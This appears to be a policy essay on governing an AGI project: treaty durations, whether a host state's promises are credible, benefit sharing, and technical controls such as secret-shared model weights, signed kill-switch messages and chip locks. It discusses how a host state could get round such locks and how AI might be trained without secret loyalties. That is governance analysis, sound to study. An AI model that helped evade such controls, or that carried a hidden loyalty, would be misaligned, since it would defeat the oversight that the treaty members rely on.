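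Bad rules have usually ended because people defied them, officials neglected them or a crisis overturned them. Capable AI systems could make some of these outcomes impossible. If such systems enforced a charter exactly as written, and no outside power could resist them, a mistake in the first version might last indefinitely. A treaty that lapsed too early could let a dangerous race resume, but a rule nobody could change might do harm for much longer.

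The two dangers mostly concern different rules. Limits on unsafe training runs and bans on secret loyalties should be hard to relax, particularly during a crisis. Rules on who votes, who receives the profits and which countries belong are more likely to look unjust later, and safety does not require them to be permanent. An agreement could set different durations for these two groups of rules.

#### Expiry dates

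A fixed term makes members decide again whether to keep the rules, and it gives weaker members leverage as the deadline approaches. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members could extend it for a fixed period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so states without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to bargain again over the nuclear powers' slow progress towards disarmament.

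Rules can also expire with nothing to replace them, and a government that wants to be free of a limit only has to let the deadline pass. Inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

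#### Staged powers

Powers can also grow or shrink on a schedule. An AGI consortium might allow its project a tenfold larger training run only after outside inspectors had approved the previous one. Founders' extra votes could fall each year until every share carried the same weight. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American funds, already asks companies with unequal voting shares to convert them to ordinary shares within seven years of listing. The people who lose power under such a schedule don't have to agree again, whereas Anthropic's founders could keep their voting share for as long as enough of them remained.

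#### Review triggers

A date set in advance may come too early or too late if nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. Members could instead review the rules whenever models pass a test, such as completing a month of AI research unaided. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows that regular reviews can work. Expert panels report at least every four years, and members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals already listed. The change binds every member without further ratification, and members have used this procedure several times to phase out chemicals sooner.

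Ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes, though, and no country expected to dominate the others by making more of them. An AI developer would have a strong reason to dispute the tests or withhold results that would trigger a review, so an independent body would have to run the tests and would need access to unreleased models.

#### What happens if the talks fail

All three remedies depend on what happens when members cannot agree on new rules. If the old rules continue, as in Intelsat, the member they favour can keep its advantage by stalling. If all the rules lapse, as with New START, a member that wants no limits can stall until they expire. An AGI treaty could avoid both problems by keeping inspections and safety limits in force while suspending the founders' extra votes and permission for larger training runs. The strongest member would then lose something it valued by refusing to negotiate.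 It could still ignore the suspension if it controlled all the data centres, so the clause would work best if other members held some of the computing power from the start.

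## Whether outsiders can trust the promises

Under every arrangement discussed so far, outsiders must rely on the state where the project operates. Foreign shareholders must trust it to leave the company alone, treaty partners must trust it to share control of the models, and countries that give up their own projects must trust it not to attack them. The host state will be most tempted to break its promises once the project succeeds, because the project is then worth the most and the partners have the least left to offer. Partners can see this in advance, and those who expect a seizure will refuse to invest or will keep a rival project going, even if the host's present leaders are sincere.

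### How a government can make itself believed

The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast described how England's government solved a similar problem after the revolution of 1688. Earlier kings had often failed to repay loans. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on much of his debt and ruined several of his bankers. After 1688 Parliament controlled taxes and watched over spending, and judges later became independent of the Crown. The Crown could borrow more because the king could no longer default without the consent of a Parliament that represented many of his lenders. By North and Weingast's figures, the government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% by the late 1730s.

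An AI project might find it harder to earn trust. The economists Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688, so lenders may have taken a generation to believe in the new system. England's lenders also had allies in Parliament, whereas foreign shareholders in an American company have no votes in Congress. Bostrom hopes that influential Americans who own shares in the same company will defend everyone's property along with their own. But Congress could seize only the foreigners' shares, and the American shareholders might gain from that.

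### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" to explain why foreign investors lose bargaining power over time. Before a company digs a mine, the government has to offer it good terms, because the company can still go elsewhere. Once the mine is running, the company cannot move it, and local staff learn to operate it. The government can then raise taxes or take over the mine. Chile nationalised its large American-owned copper mines in 1971, and deducted so much for past "excess profits" that it offered the main owners almost no compensation.

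A host state's temptation to break its promise and seize an AI company grows with the company's profits. Suppose the company earns $100 billion a year and the state taxes a quarter of it. Seizing the company without compensation would give the state the other $75 billion a year, or $750 billion over ten years. If breaking its promise would cost the state $2 trillion in lost investment and trade, it has good reason to keep the promise. If profits rise to $1 trillion a year, seizure would bring in $7.5 trillion over ten years, and the same penalty would no longer deter it. The penalty may also shrink, because a state with AGI might need much less foreign capital and expertise.

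Vernon's theory fits mines better than factories. In 1987, Stephen Kobrin tested it on manufacturing in developing countries and found no general decline in the companies' bargaining power over time, because their hosts kept needing new technology. AI developers are in a similar position. A government that seized one would get its existing models but would still need its staff to build the next one. Developers would lose that protection if the models could do the research themselves.

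### What property law has protected

#### Compensation and emergency powers in the United States

Under the Fifth Amendment, compensation is usually the property's fair market value on the day of the taking. Shareholders who expected their stake to grow tenfold would get only its current price. The government can also take the property first and pay later.

President Truman seized steel mills in 1952, and their owners got them back eight weeks later, when the Supreme Court ruled against him. The companies won because Congress had not authorised the seizure. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson explained that a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval. The ruling therefore protects a company from a president acting alone, but much less from a president and Congress acting together.

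Foreign shareholders also risk having their shares frozen or confiscated. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a US president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The owner keeps legal title but cannot sell the shares, vote them or collect dividends, and American courts have generally not treated such a freeze as a taking that requires payment. Since 2001 the president has also been able to confiscate foreign property during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States.

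The US government has seized a technology company before. In 1942 it took nearly all the shares of General Aniline & Film, a chemical maker, because it believed Germans controlled the company through a Swiss holding company. The holding company fought the seizure for two decades. The government sold the shares in 1965 for about $329 million, and the holding company received a little over a third of the proceeds under a settlement.

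#### Investment arbitration and Yukos

Many investment treaties let a foreign owner bring a claim against a government before an international tribunal. If the government refuses to pay an award, the owner can ask courts in other countries to seize its commercial property there. The United States has no such treaty with China. The US model treaty also lets each government take any measure it considers necessary for its essential security, and a government seizing an AGI company would surely use that exception.

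Even investors who win a claim may collect very little. Russia broke up the oil company Yukos in the mid-2000s after arresting its main owner, and the state company Rosneft acquired the main production unit at a discount of more than 60%. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay the former majority shareholders $50 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments. According to Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*, this is still the largest investment arbitration award ever made. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025, and a London judge cleared the way for enforcement in Britain in March 2026.

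With interest, the claim now exceeds $65 billion. The shareholders have recovered about $1.9 million, or about 3 cents for every $1,000 owed, mostly by selling vodka trademarks (The Moscow Times, *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute*, 2026). Russia is appealing in England, where the court ordered it in October 2026 to put up nearly £1 million in security because of a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Simson, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*, 2026). A judge in Washington is considering whether to pause the American enforcement case until an appeals court decides a similar one (Law360, *Pause Mulled In $50B Yukos, Russia Award Case*).

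#### Russia's immobilised reserves

A rival government that bought shares in an American AI company would also remember that European Union governments froze the reserves of Russia's central bank after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In December 2025 they extended the freeze indefinitely. Most of the money is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) puts the amount there at €204 billion.

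Russia still owns the reserves but cannot use them or collect the income. Euroclear earned about €20.7 billion in interest on blocked Russian assets between 2022 and September 2026 and has passed about €8 billion to a European fund for Ukraine, according to the yearly figures in Interfax's *Доходы Euroclear от замороженных активов РФ за девять месяцев сократились на 6%* (2026). Russia's central bank challenged the freeze in a Luxembourg court in March 2026, according to Banker's *Euroclear облекчи правилата за притежателите на замразени руски ценни книжа* (2026). In May it won a judgment in Moscow for 18.2 trillion roubles against Euroclear, which is contesting the judgment in Belgium. About €13 billion of the frozen assets belongs to private Russian investors, who had no say in the invasion.

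European governments have so far not taken the principal. Senior EU officials told The Kyiv Independent that using the assets was their least desired option for financing Ukraine, and even moving them to another custodian would create legal and business risks for Euroclear. Concern for reputation can therefore give foreign property some protection, even during a war. But an owner that wanted shares to influence an AI project would gain little from keeping legal title to them if it could not use them.

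#### TikTok's forced sale

A government can also make a foreign owner sell to someone else, without paying anything itself. Before the Supreme Court upheld the 2024 law on TikTok, an appeals court in Washington rejected the claim that the law took the company's property without compensation, partly because its Chinese parent, ByteDance, could still sell the American business.

The sale closed in January 2026. A group of investors including the software company Oracle now owns 50% of the American venture, affiliates of existing ByteDance investors own about 30%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9% (Duffy 2026, *The deal to secure TikTok’s future in the US has finally closed*). American officials valued the venture at about $14 billion, while analysts had earlier valued TikTok's whole American business at $35 billion to $50 billion (Jacobs, *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts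 a ban*).

The difference overstates ByteDance's loss. Levine (2026) reported in *TikTok seals long-awaited deal to operate in US, averts nationwide ban* that ByteDance was expected to keep the advertising and shopping businesses and lease its algorithm to the new company. Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty* notes that the amount ByteDance received is unclear. ByteDance got better terms than most of the owners described here, probably because Beijing had to approve the deal and the algorithm was in China.

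#### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, has belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech since 2018. The Dutch government took effective control in late September 2025 on national security grounds, and a court suspended the Chinese chief executive in October over claims of mismanagement. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda and other carmakers had to stop some production. China lifted the block after Trump met Xi, and the Dutch government gave up control in November as a "show of goodwill", according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

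The court's measures stayed in force. An independent administrator has held the voting rights to Wingtech's shares since October 2025, as reported in Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the court allowed its appointed officials to seek investors for a majority or minority stake. Wingtech calls the plans expropriation, which the officials deny. Wingtech says it faces fines of up to €300 million if it interferes, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

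A Chinese court has frozen $318 million in assets of Nexperia and a related company, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech lost control of Nexperia mostly through ordinary company law, which an open AI company would rely on for protection.

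| Property | What the state did | Position in late 2026 | What the owner has recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American steel mills | The president seized them in 1952 | Dispute ended in 1952 | The mills, after eight weeks |
| Yukos | Russia broke up the company | Owners are pursuing over $65 billion | About $1.9 million |
| Russian reserves | EU governments froze them | The freeze has no end date | Nothing, though Russia keeps title |
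| TikTok's American business | Congress ordered a sale or a ban | Sale closed in January 2026 | An undisclosed price and 19.9% of the venture |
| Nexperia | A Dutch court removed the owner's votes | Officials are looking for investors | No control outside China, though Wingtech keeps title |

The table helps show what happens when a government decides that a foreign owner is a security risk. It can't show how often governments seize property, because it covers famous disputes, and millions of foreigners own American shares without any trouble. Only the domestic owners got everything back, and their dispute was with a president who had acted without Congress.

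### The wartime promises to Britain

Allies may trust each other more than rivals do, but the closest precedent is discouraging. In 1941 Britain's atomic bomb research was at least as advanced as America's, and Roosevelt suggested that the two countries work together, but Churchill's government responded coolly. By July 1942 the American effort was growing fast, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". Early in 1943 the Americans cut off most of the exchange of information because they no longer needed much help.

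Churchill got atomic cooperation with the United States restored. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two countries promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give information to third parties without each other's consent. Britain accepted that the American president would decide its share of any commercial benefits. In September 1944, Churchill and Roosevelt also signed a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, promising full military and commercial collaboration after the war until both sides agreed to end it. When Roosevelt died, American officials could not find their copy, apparently because somebody had filed it with naval papers.

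In November 1945 Truman promised Britain and Canada "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Nine months later he signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made it a crime to share the most important information with any foreign country. The exchange stopped, although British scientists had helped design the bomb at Los Alamos.

Secrecy from Congress was a large part of the reason. Roosevelt had made the promises without asking the Senate to approve them. Most of the members who wrote the 1946 law did not know the agreements existed, so they had no reason to make an exception for Britain. Senator Brien McMahon, the law's main sponsor, reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such act if he had seen the Quebec Agreement. The administration could have told Congress in time, but it would have had to admit that Britain held a veto over American use of the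 bomb. When leading senators learned of the veto in May 1947, they were furious and wanted it removed.

Britain still had some influence through its share of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it gave up its veto and let the United States have most of the available ore for two years, in exchange for limited technical information. It had already decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Congress reopened a full exchange in 1958, after a gap of twelve years. Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb the year before, so it again had something to offer the Americans.

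An AGI consortium could avoid some of this by publishing its main terms and getting Congress to approve them. A later Congress could still override the treaty, but its members would know they were breaking a promise, and allies could campaign against the change before it passed. The government could show a committee of Congress any secret clauses, such as those on who can shut down a data centre. However, approval by Congress would not help allies whose contribution had begun to lose its value.

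### Technical and physical safeguards

If allies cannot rely on the host's courts or legislature, they can ask to control something the project needs. Bostrom's proposed company would keep some data centres and model weights abroad for this reason, and Forethought's proposed consortium would use foreign data centres, divided model weights and kill switches.

#### Data centres in several countries

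Nexperia is a rough test of spreading assets across borders. According to Evertiq, the court-appointed officials say that Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries and that they themselves run the rest. China's control of one plant hurt carmakers around the world within weeks and gave China bargaining power, but it did not restore Wingtech's votes. Both halves of the company are probably worse off.

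Data centres would give allies less bargaining power than chip plants do. Nexperia's European plants make wafers that its Chinese plant turns into finished chips, so each side depends on the other. A data centre with a complete copy of the model can keep running without the others. A host country that seized the half of the project's data centres on its territory would lose the other half of the computing power but none of the model's abilities, and it could then replace the lost computing power by taking over other companies' data centres there. Each country with a copy would also be another place where someone could steal the model.

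#### Splitting the weights

Members could reduce the risk of theft by encrypting the weights and dividing the key through secret sharing. Just as two points determine a straight line, six points determine a polynomial curve of degree five. The key is the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, and each of nine members receives one point on the curve. Any six members can combine their points to recover the curve and the key. Five members together learn nothing about the key, because curves through their five points can cross the axis at any height. (Real systems use whole numbers within a fixed range, but the principle is the same.) Any four members can therefore keep the weights locked by withholding their points, since only five others remain.

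This protects a stored file well, but it does much less for a model in use, which the project has to decrypt.

#### Signed permission to keep running

Under Bostrom's scheme, countries can stop a model that is already running by withholding their signed messages, because the data centres switch off if they receive too few. With nine key-holders and four messages needed, stopping the work takes six refusals, since five would still leave four messages. In general, if M countries hold keys and the data centres need N messages, stopping the work takes M − N + 1 refusals.

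How well the scheme protects allies depends on N. The table covers the case in which the United States is one of the nine and wants to continue.

| Messages needed | Countries needed to stop the work | Allies the US needs to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 |

If the data centres needed messages from only four of the nine countries to keep running, the United States could ignore five of its eight allies as long as the other three cooperated. If they needed all nine, any one ally could threaten to stop the project to win concessions. If each country independently failed to send one message in a hundred, requiring all nine would also shut the data centres down by accident in about 8.6% of periods, while requiring six would do so in about one period in 800,000. Six therefore looks like a better compromise than four, since any four allies could halt the work and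 accidental shutdowns would be very rare.

#### What hardware can do now

Nobody has built even a prototype system for shared cryptographic control of training runs on AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty ways to monitor or control computing and put this one in the lowest category, "speculative". Engineers have not settled how to manage the keys or what happens when a country does not respond.

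Off-switches inside chips are somewhat further along. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits on each chip need a fresh licence at intervals, and the chip breaks down if none arrives. Ansari still classes these off-switches as needing research. He cites an estimate that built-in controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. Counting from April 2026, when he published the review, members would wait until at least late 2031 and perhaps until 2034.

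Today's methods can reveal a broken promise but cannot prevent one. They include inspections, cloud companies' records and measurements of electricity use. Members may also soon be able to check where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers, since no signal travels faster than light. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than $1 million over several years. Allies could use it to confirm that the project's chips had not left Japan or the Netherlands.

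A host state could get around a lock in many ways, because it controls the buildings and the people inside them. It could copy the weights before the dispute became public, or keep a supply of chips without locks. Breaking into chips one at a time in a laboratory would be too slow for a cluster of many thousands, but a state could have a hidden weakness built in during design or manufacture. Nvidia, which would build the locks, is an American company, so the state they are meant to restrain has legal power over it.

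For these reasons Ansari argues that chips need only show evidence of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records to detect cheating. That standard is realistic, but it helps only if the other members can still respond when they find cheating.

The US government may also refuse to give anyone else an off switch. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly because the company could offer updates to a model it had already delivered. The Pentagon would be very unlikely to let allied governments turn off the computers that run its most important systems, unless those governments accepted the same switches on their own territory and military work took place elsewhere.

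### A party with a decisive lead

All of these safeguards rely on consequences for breaking a promise, and a large enough lead in AI could remove those consequences. A state whose AI could replace foreign chips, defeat foreign armies and bypass any lock could ignore a court judgment or a missing signature. This possibility is why MacAskill and Hadshar treat the first project as a potential world government. If they are right about the intelligence explosion, a promise to share power afterwards depends on the goodwill of whoever leads the project at the time.

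One reply is that the safeguards could keep the host from gaining such a lead over its partners. If the other members already had the same model and half of the computing power when the host broke away, it would start only slightly ahead of them. This is the best argument for placing real assets abroad from the start. The partners would also need staff who could use and improve the model without American help, and current proposals contain little about training them. The safeguards would not help countries outside the consortium.

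The AI models might also refuse to help the host break the treaty. Forethought's draft treaty provides for limits on the values the developer trains into the AI, so that it is not loyal to any single country or person. A host that relied on AI for its research and armed forces would then find it hard to break the treaty without the AI's cooperation. The members would need a reliable way to check that the training had worked and that nobody had added a secret loyalty. The host could try to retrain the models, but that would take time, and inspectors inside the project might notice.

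Bostrom suggests that outsiders might be well provided for even without a large stake in the project. If AI created astronomical wealth, a single slightly generous owner could make everyone alive rich by giving away 0.1% of their fortune, and a small foreign-aid budget could do the same. He adds that rival governments may not find this realistic enough to reassure them beforehand, and that some people care about having more than others, however much they have. Such gifts would also not give other countries a vote on what the AI does.

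The amount of trust an outsider needs depends on what it has to give up. Suppose an investor pays $100 for a share that will be worth $300 if the host keeps its word and nothing otherwise. The investor breaks even on average if the host has a one-in-three chance of keeping its word. Many people would take that bet, and a lower price could make up for even less trust. An ally with no realistic AI project of its own might also join on weak promises, since it would probably have no influence otherwise. China would have to give up its own project and might lose its independence if the host broke its promise, so no discount on the shares would persuade it.

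## Who would receive the benefits

Most countries have no AI project to give up, so they care mainly about what they would get from someone else's. A transformative AI project could share its profits, access to its models, and natural resources that become valuable once AI makes them cheap to exploit.

| Benefit | Instruments that reach it | How the project or its host could withhold it |
|---|---|---|
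| Profits | Windfall clauses, taxes, profit caps, shares held for the public | Keep the earnings, change the formula or freeze the shares |
| Use of the models | Sales contracts, treaty promises of access, published weights | Switch off the service, though nobody can recall published weights |
| New resources | Treaties on areas outside any country's territory | Stay outside the treaty and start extracting |

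A country that receives one of these benefits may still lack the others. Even a rich country can't buy access to a model if the owner refuses to sell, as Anthropic did in September 2025 to companies with majority Chinese ownership. MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, lets countries in good standing buy access to some models, but only members may buy the best chips. A non-member could therefore use some of the consortium's models but would struggle to build its own, or to run published weights on a large scale.

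### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise now to give away part of any extremely large profits they earn later. The obligation depends on annual profit before tax as a share of world output. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band. The last column shows the paper's example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

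| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Payment on a $5 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Profit does not reach this band |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. The rates are only an illustration. The money would go to a separate body that spends it for the common good, ideally worldwide.

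When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the Saudi state oil company earned more than 0.1% of world output. Alphabet has since passed that mark, earning roughly $160 billion before tax in 2025, when world output was about $117 trillion. It would have owed around $400 million. No company is close to the 20% band.

An early promise appeals to a company mainly because it costs little. A shorter version of *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) assumes a 1% chance that a signatory will owe $488.12 billion every year from 2060. It discounts future payments at 10% a year and puts the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. The same assumptions seem to give closer to $1 billion, but either sum is small for a large technology company.

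That advantage disappears as success becomes likely. A company with a 20% chance of owing the same yearly amount, starting in ten years, would face an expected cost of about $410 billion, more than a third of what Anthropic's shares were worth at the offer price. A cost that high would also weaken the legal case for signing. Delaware courts require corporate gifts to be reasonable, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause meets this test because its expected cost is low on the day of signing. A public benefit corporation has more freedom to give, but its investors would still notice the expected cost.

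#### Avoidance

A company might avoid a profit-sharing clause by booking its profits in a subsidiary that never signed it. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of the whole group. A company might also pay everything out as dividends before the clause is met, but a binding clause would create a debt, and a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its debts.

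Selling the technology to a company that has not signed is a harder case. *The Windfall Clause* argues that the sale price would itself count as profit, so the seller would gain nothing by accepting less than the full value. This argument works for a sale after the windfall has begun, but much less well for an earlier one. If world output is $120 trillion, a company that sells an unfinished model for $1 trillion stays below the 20% band and owes about $8.8 billion. The buyer could then earn trillions every year and owe nothing.

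#### Enforcement

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, by a law student who later shelved the project, examines what an English court could do if a company breached the clause. The court would normally award damages for the expected loss, but not for a loss it considered "remote speculation". Judges might see a trillion-dollar profit that way until shortly before it arrived. A court would also not force a company to break a contract with an innocent buyer of its technology. Breaking the promise could therefore be cheaper than keeping it. In the paper's example, a company with a 30% chance of being made to pay in full would reduce its expected bill from $488 billion to $146 billion by breaching.

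The student suggests letting a panel of experts set the damages. Another suggestion is to promise a special class of shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order the delivery of something unique. Neither is foolproof, and the company would probably insist on experts who doubted that AI would advance quickly.

A company earning 2% of world output might be strong enough to intimidate a court or buy political protection. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the body that distributes the money a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. They accept that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

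#### Effects on investment

Investors might prefer companies that have not signed, which would favour the less generous developers. O'Keefe and colleagues would let signatories pay in non-voting shares and sell new investors shares with first claim on profits. The clause could also make some useful projects unprofitable. Suppose a project returns 20% before tax and the company pays 25% corporate tax. If the clause takes another 20% of the pre-tax profit, the return falls to 11%. At the 50% rate it falls to 5%, less than most investors would accept for a risky project.

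### Taxes, profit caps and the OpenAI Foundation

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxes may be better than a private promise, because elected governments set them and can enforce them. They defend the clause mainly because a few companies could adopt it without waiting for a political majority, and because it could pay people abroad. A tax mostly benefits the citizens of the country that collects it. More than 135 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from two of its main rules. Poor countries are therefore unlikely to tax an American AGI company heavily without the US government's consent.

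A profit cap limits what investors can earn and passes everything above the limit to someone else. OpenAI's first outside investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would get the rest. In October 2025, a recapitalisation replaced this arrangement with a stake of about 26% for the nonprofit.

The two devices pay out in different circumstances. If investors put in $10 billion under a 100-fold cap, they keep the first $1 trillion.

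| Total paid out over time | Foundation's share under the cap | Foundation's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation does better with the stake than with the cap if OpenAI is merely very successful, but far worse if OpenAI captures much of the world economy, the extreme case for which the founders introduced the cap. The foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would restore some of what it gave up. Its directors choose who benefits from its money, and no government or member of the public outside the United States has a legal claim to any of it.

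### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund holds investments for a whole population. Alaska's voters created one in 1976 through a constitutional amendment that sets aside at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first, but it bought only about a third as much.

Norway's parliament set up a much larger fund in 1990. It is worth over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). The government spends roughly the fund's expected return, about 3% a year, through the ordinary budget rather than sending citizens cheques. The fund invests only abroad so that oil money does not overheat Norway's economy.

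Alaska and Norway controlled their oil before they earned income from it. Alaska owns the land under its largest oil fields, and Norway owns the oil beneath its seabed and taxes the profits at 78%. Companies needed permission from these governments to drill. No government owns the ideas and data behind AI in the same way, so a public fund would have to buy its shares, receive them as a gift or take them.

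Buying enough shares to influence an AI company would be difficult. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a fund that gives everyone in the world voting rights over its holdings in AI companies. They point out that boards often use takeover defences against anyone who acquires more than 10% or 15% of a company's shares, and that the founders' shares in Alphabet would keep such a fund from gaining control at any price.

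#### Proposals of 2025 and 2026

President Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan an American sovereign wealth fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which began circulating in April 2026, proposed its own version, a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. *OpenAI unveils New Deal blueprint for superintelligence* reports that OpenAI also suggested taxing companies that replace workers with automated systems.

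In June 2026 Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner" in the AI companies. Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan* reported that industry figures had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. Vice President JD Vance called the idea "predistribution", meaning that people would own part of the gains from the start instead of waiting for later taxes and benefits. Financial Express' *Trump open to 'Sovereign Wealth' fund for AI stakes, says JD Vance* reported that Musk preferred direct payments from the Treasury.

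The proposals differ widely in how much each person would receive. The 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed would be worth about $43 billion at its valuation of $852 billion, or a one-time sum of roughly $125 for each American. Under Sanders's bill, AI companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales would hand over half their stock. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects a $7 trillion fund, which would pay every American $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. That dividend looks optimistic, since large American companies pay an average of about 1.2% and fast-growing ones often pay nothing. At 1.2%, each person would get about $250 a year, unless the fund sold shares.

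Sanders also wants to share control through an independent seven-member commission that would hold voting shares, according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026). The president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them, so a president whose party held the Senate could eventually shape both the regulators and the largest shareholder. The commission would have sweeping influence over the AI sector and the wider American economy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy*.

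Even a small government stake in an AI company creates a conflict of interest, a concern that *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises about OpenAI's offer. A safety order that delayed a profitable model would cost the Treasury money as well as the company. Americans who each received $1,000 a year from AI companies would have a similar reason to oppose a pause.

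The US government is already a large shareholder in other industries. By late October 2026 it had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Analysts told Mint that some of the deals rest on untested legal authority. The government's stake in Intel fell from a peak of $61 billion to about $41 billion within weeks, so a household that relied on AI dividends would need a fund with many other investments.

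All these proposals would pay only Americans, although some of the arguments for them apply to everyone. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that Sanders says AI companies should share their wealth because AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity. *Democratising AI* (2023) similarly treats profit-sharing as compensation for centuries of human work in the training data. People outside the United States, including in Lagos and Jakarta, also wrote some of that data.

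### MacAskill's reserve for every country

MacAskill's consortium would pay non-member countries directly. It would divide half of its 10% reserve equally among countries in good standing and the other half in proportion to their populations.

If the project distributes $1 trillion a year, the reserve receives $100 billion. If 190 countries qualify, and they contain nearly all of the world's 8.2 billion people, splitting half of that $100 billion equally among them gives each country about $263 million. Splitting the other half by population adds about $6.10 per inhabitant.

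| | India | Iceland |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.46 billion | 395,000 |
| Equal share | $263 million | $263 million |
| Population share | $8.9 billion | $2.4 million |
| Total | $9.2 billion | $266 million |
| Per person | $6.30 | $670 |

An Icelander would get over a hundred times as much as an Indian, though Iceland is one of the world's richest countries. If the whole reserve were divided in proportion to population, each would get about $12. Splitting half of it equally among countries may help win over small states, which have as many votes as large ones in most international bodies, but it is hard to defend as a way to reduce poverty.

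The reserve would also give China, the country that matters most, little reason to give up its own frontier models. China would receive about $8.9 billion a year in return, less than 0.05% of its economy. The threat of losing AI-related trade would probably influence Beijing more. To pay everyone on Earth $1,000 a year from only the half of the reserve shared out by population, the project would need to distribute $164 trillion a year, more than the world now produces. The reserve could end poverty only if AI made the world economy several times larger.

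It would still pay much more than the windfall clause at first. On a profit of $1 trillion, with world output at $120 trillion, the clause would require $8.8 billion. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example of a $5 trillion profit in 2060, it would pay $500 billion and the clause $488 billion.

### Resources that nobody owns yet

MacAskill's draft also promises countries in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" but does not define "fair". Better machines might make it profitable to mine the deep ocean floor, extract fusion fuel from seawater, or collect minerals and sunlight in space. Sharing the project's profits would not distribute this wealth if another company or state claimed the resources first. Governments have already tried to write rules for the deep ocean floor and space.

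#### The deep seabed

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and its minerals, the "common heritage of mankind". No state may claim any part of it. The International Seabed Authority acts for humanity as a whole, issuing mining contracts and sharing out the proceeds with particular attention to developing countries.

Under the 1982 terms, the Authority would have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private applicant would have to identify two sites of equal estimated value, and the Authority would keep one of them for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Miners would have to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair terms, and production limits would protect countries that mined the same metals on land. President Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrial countries also stayed out.

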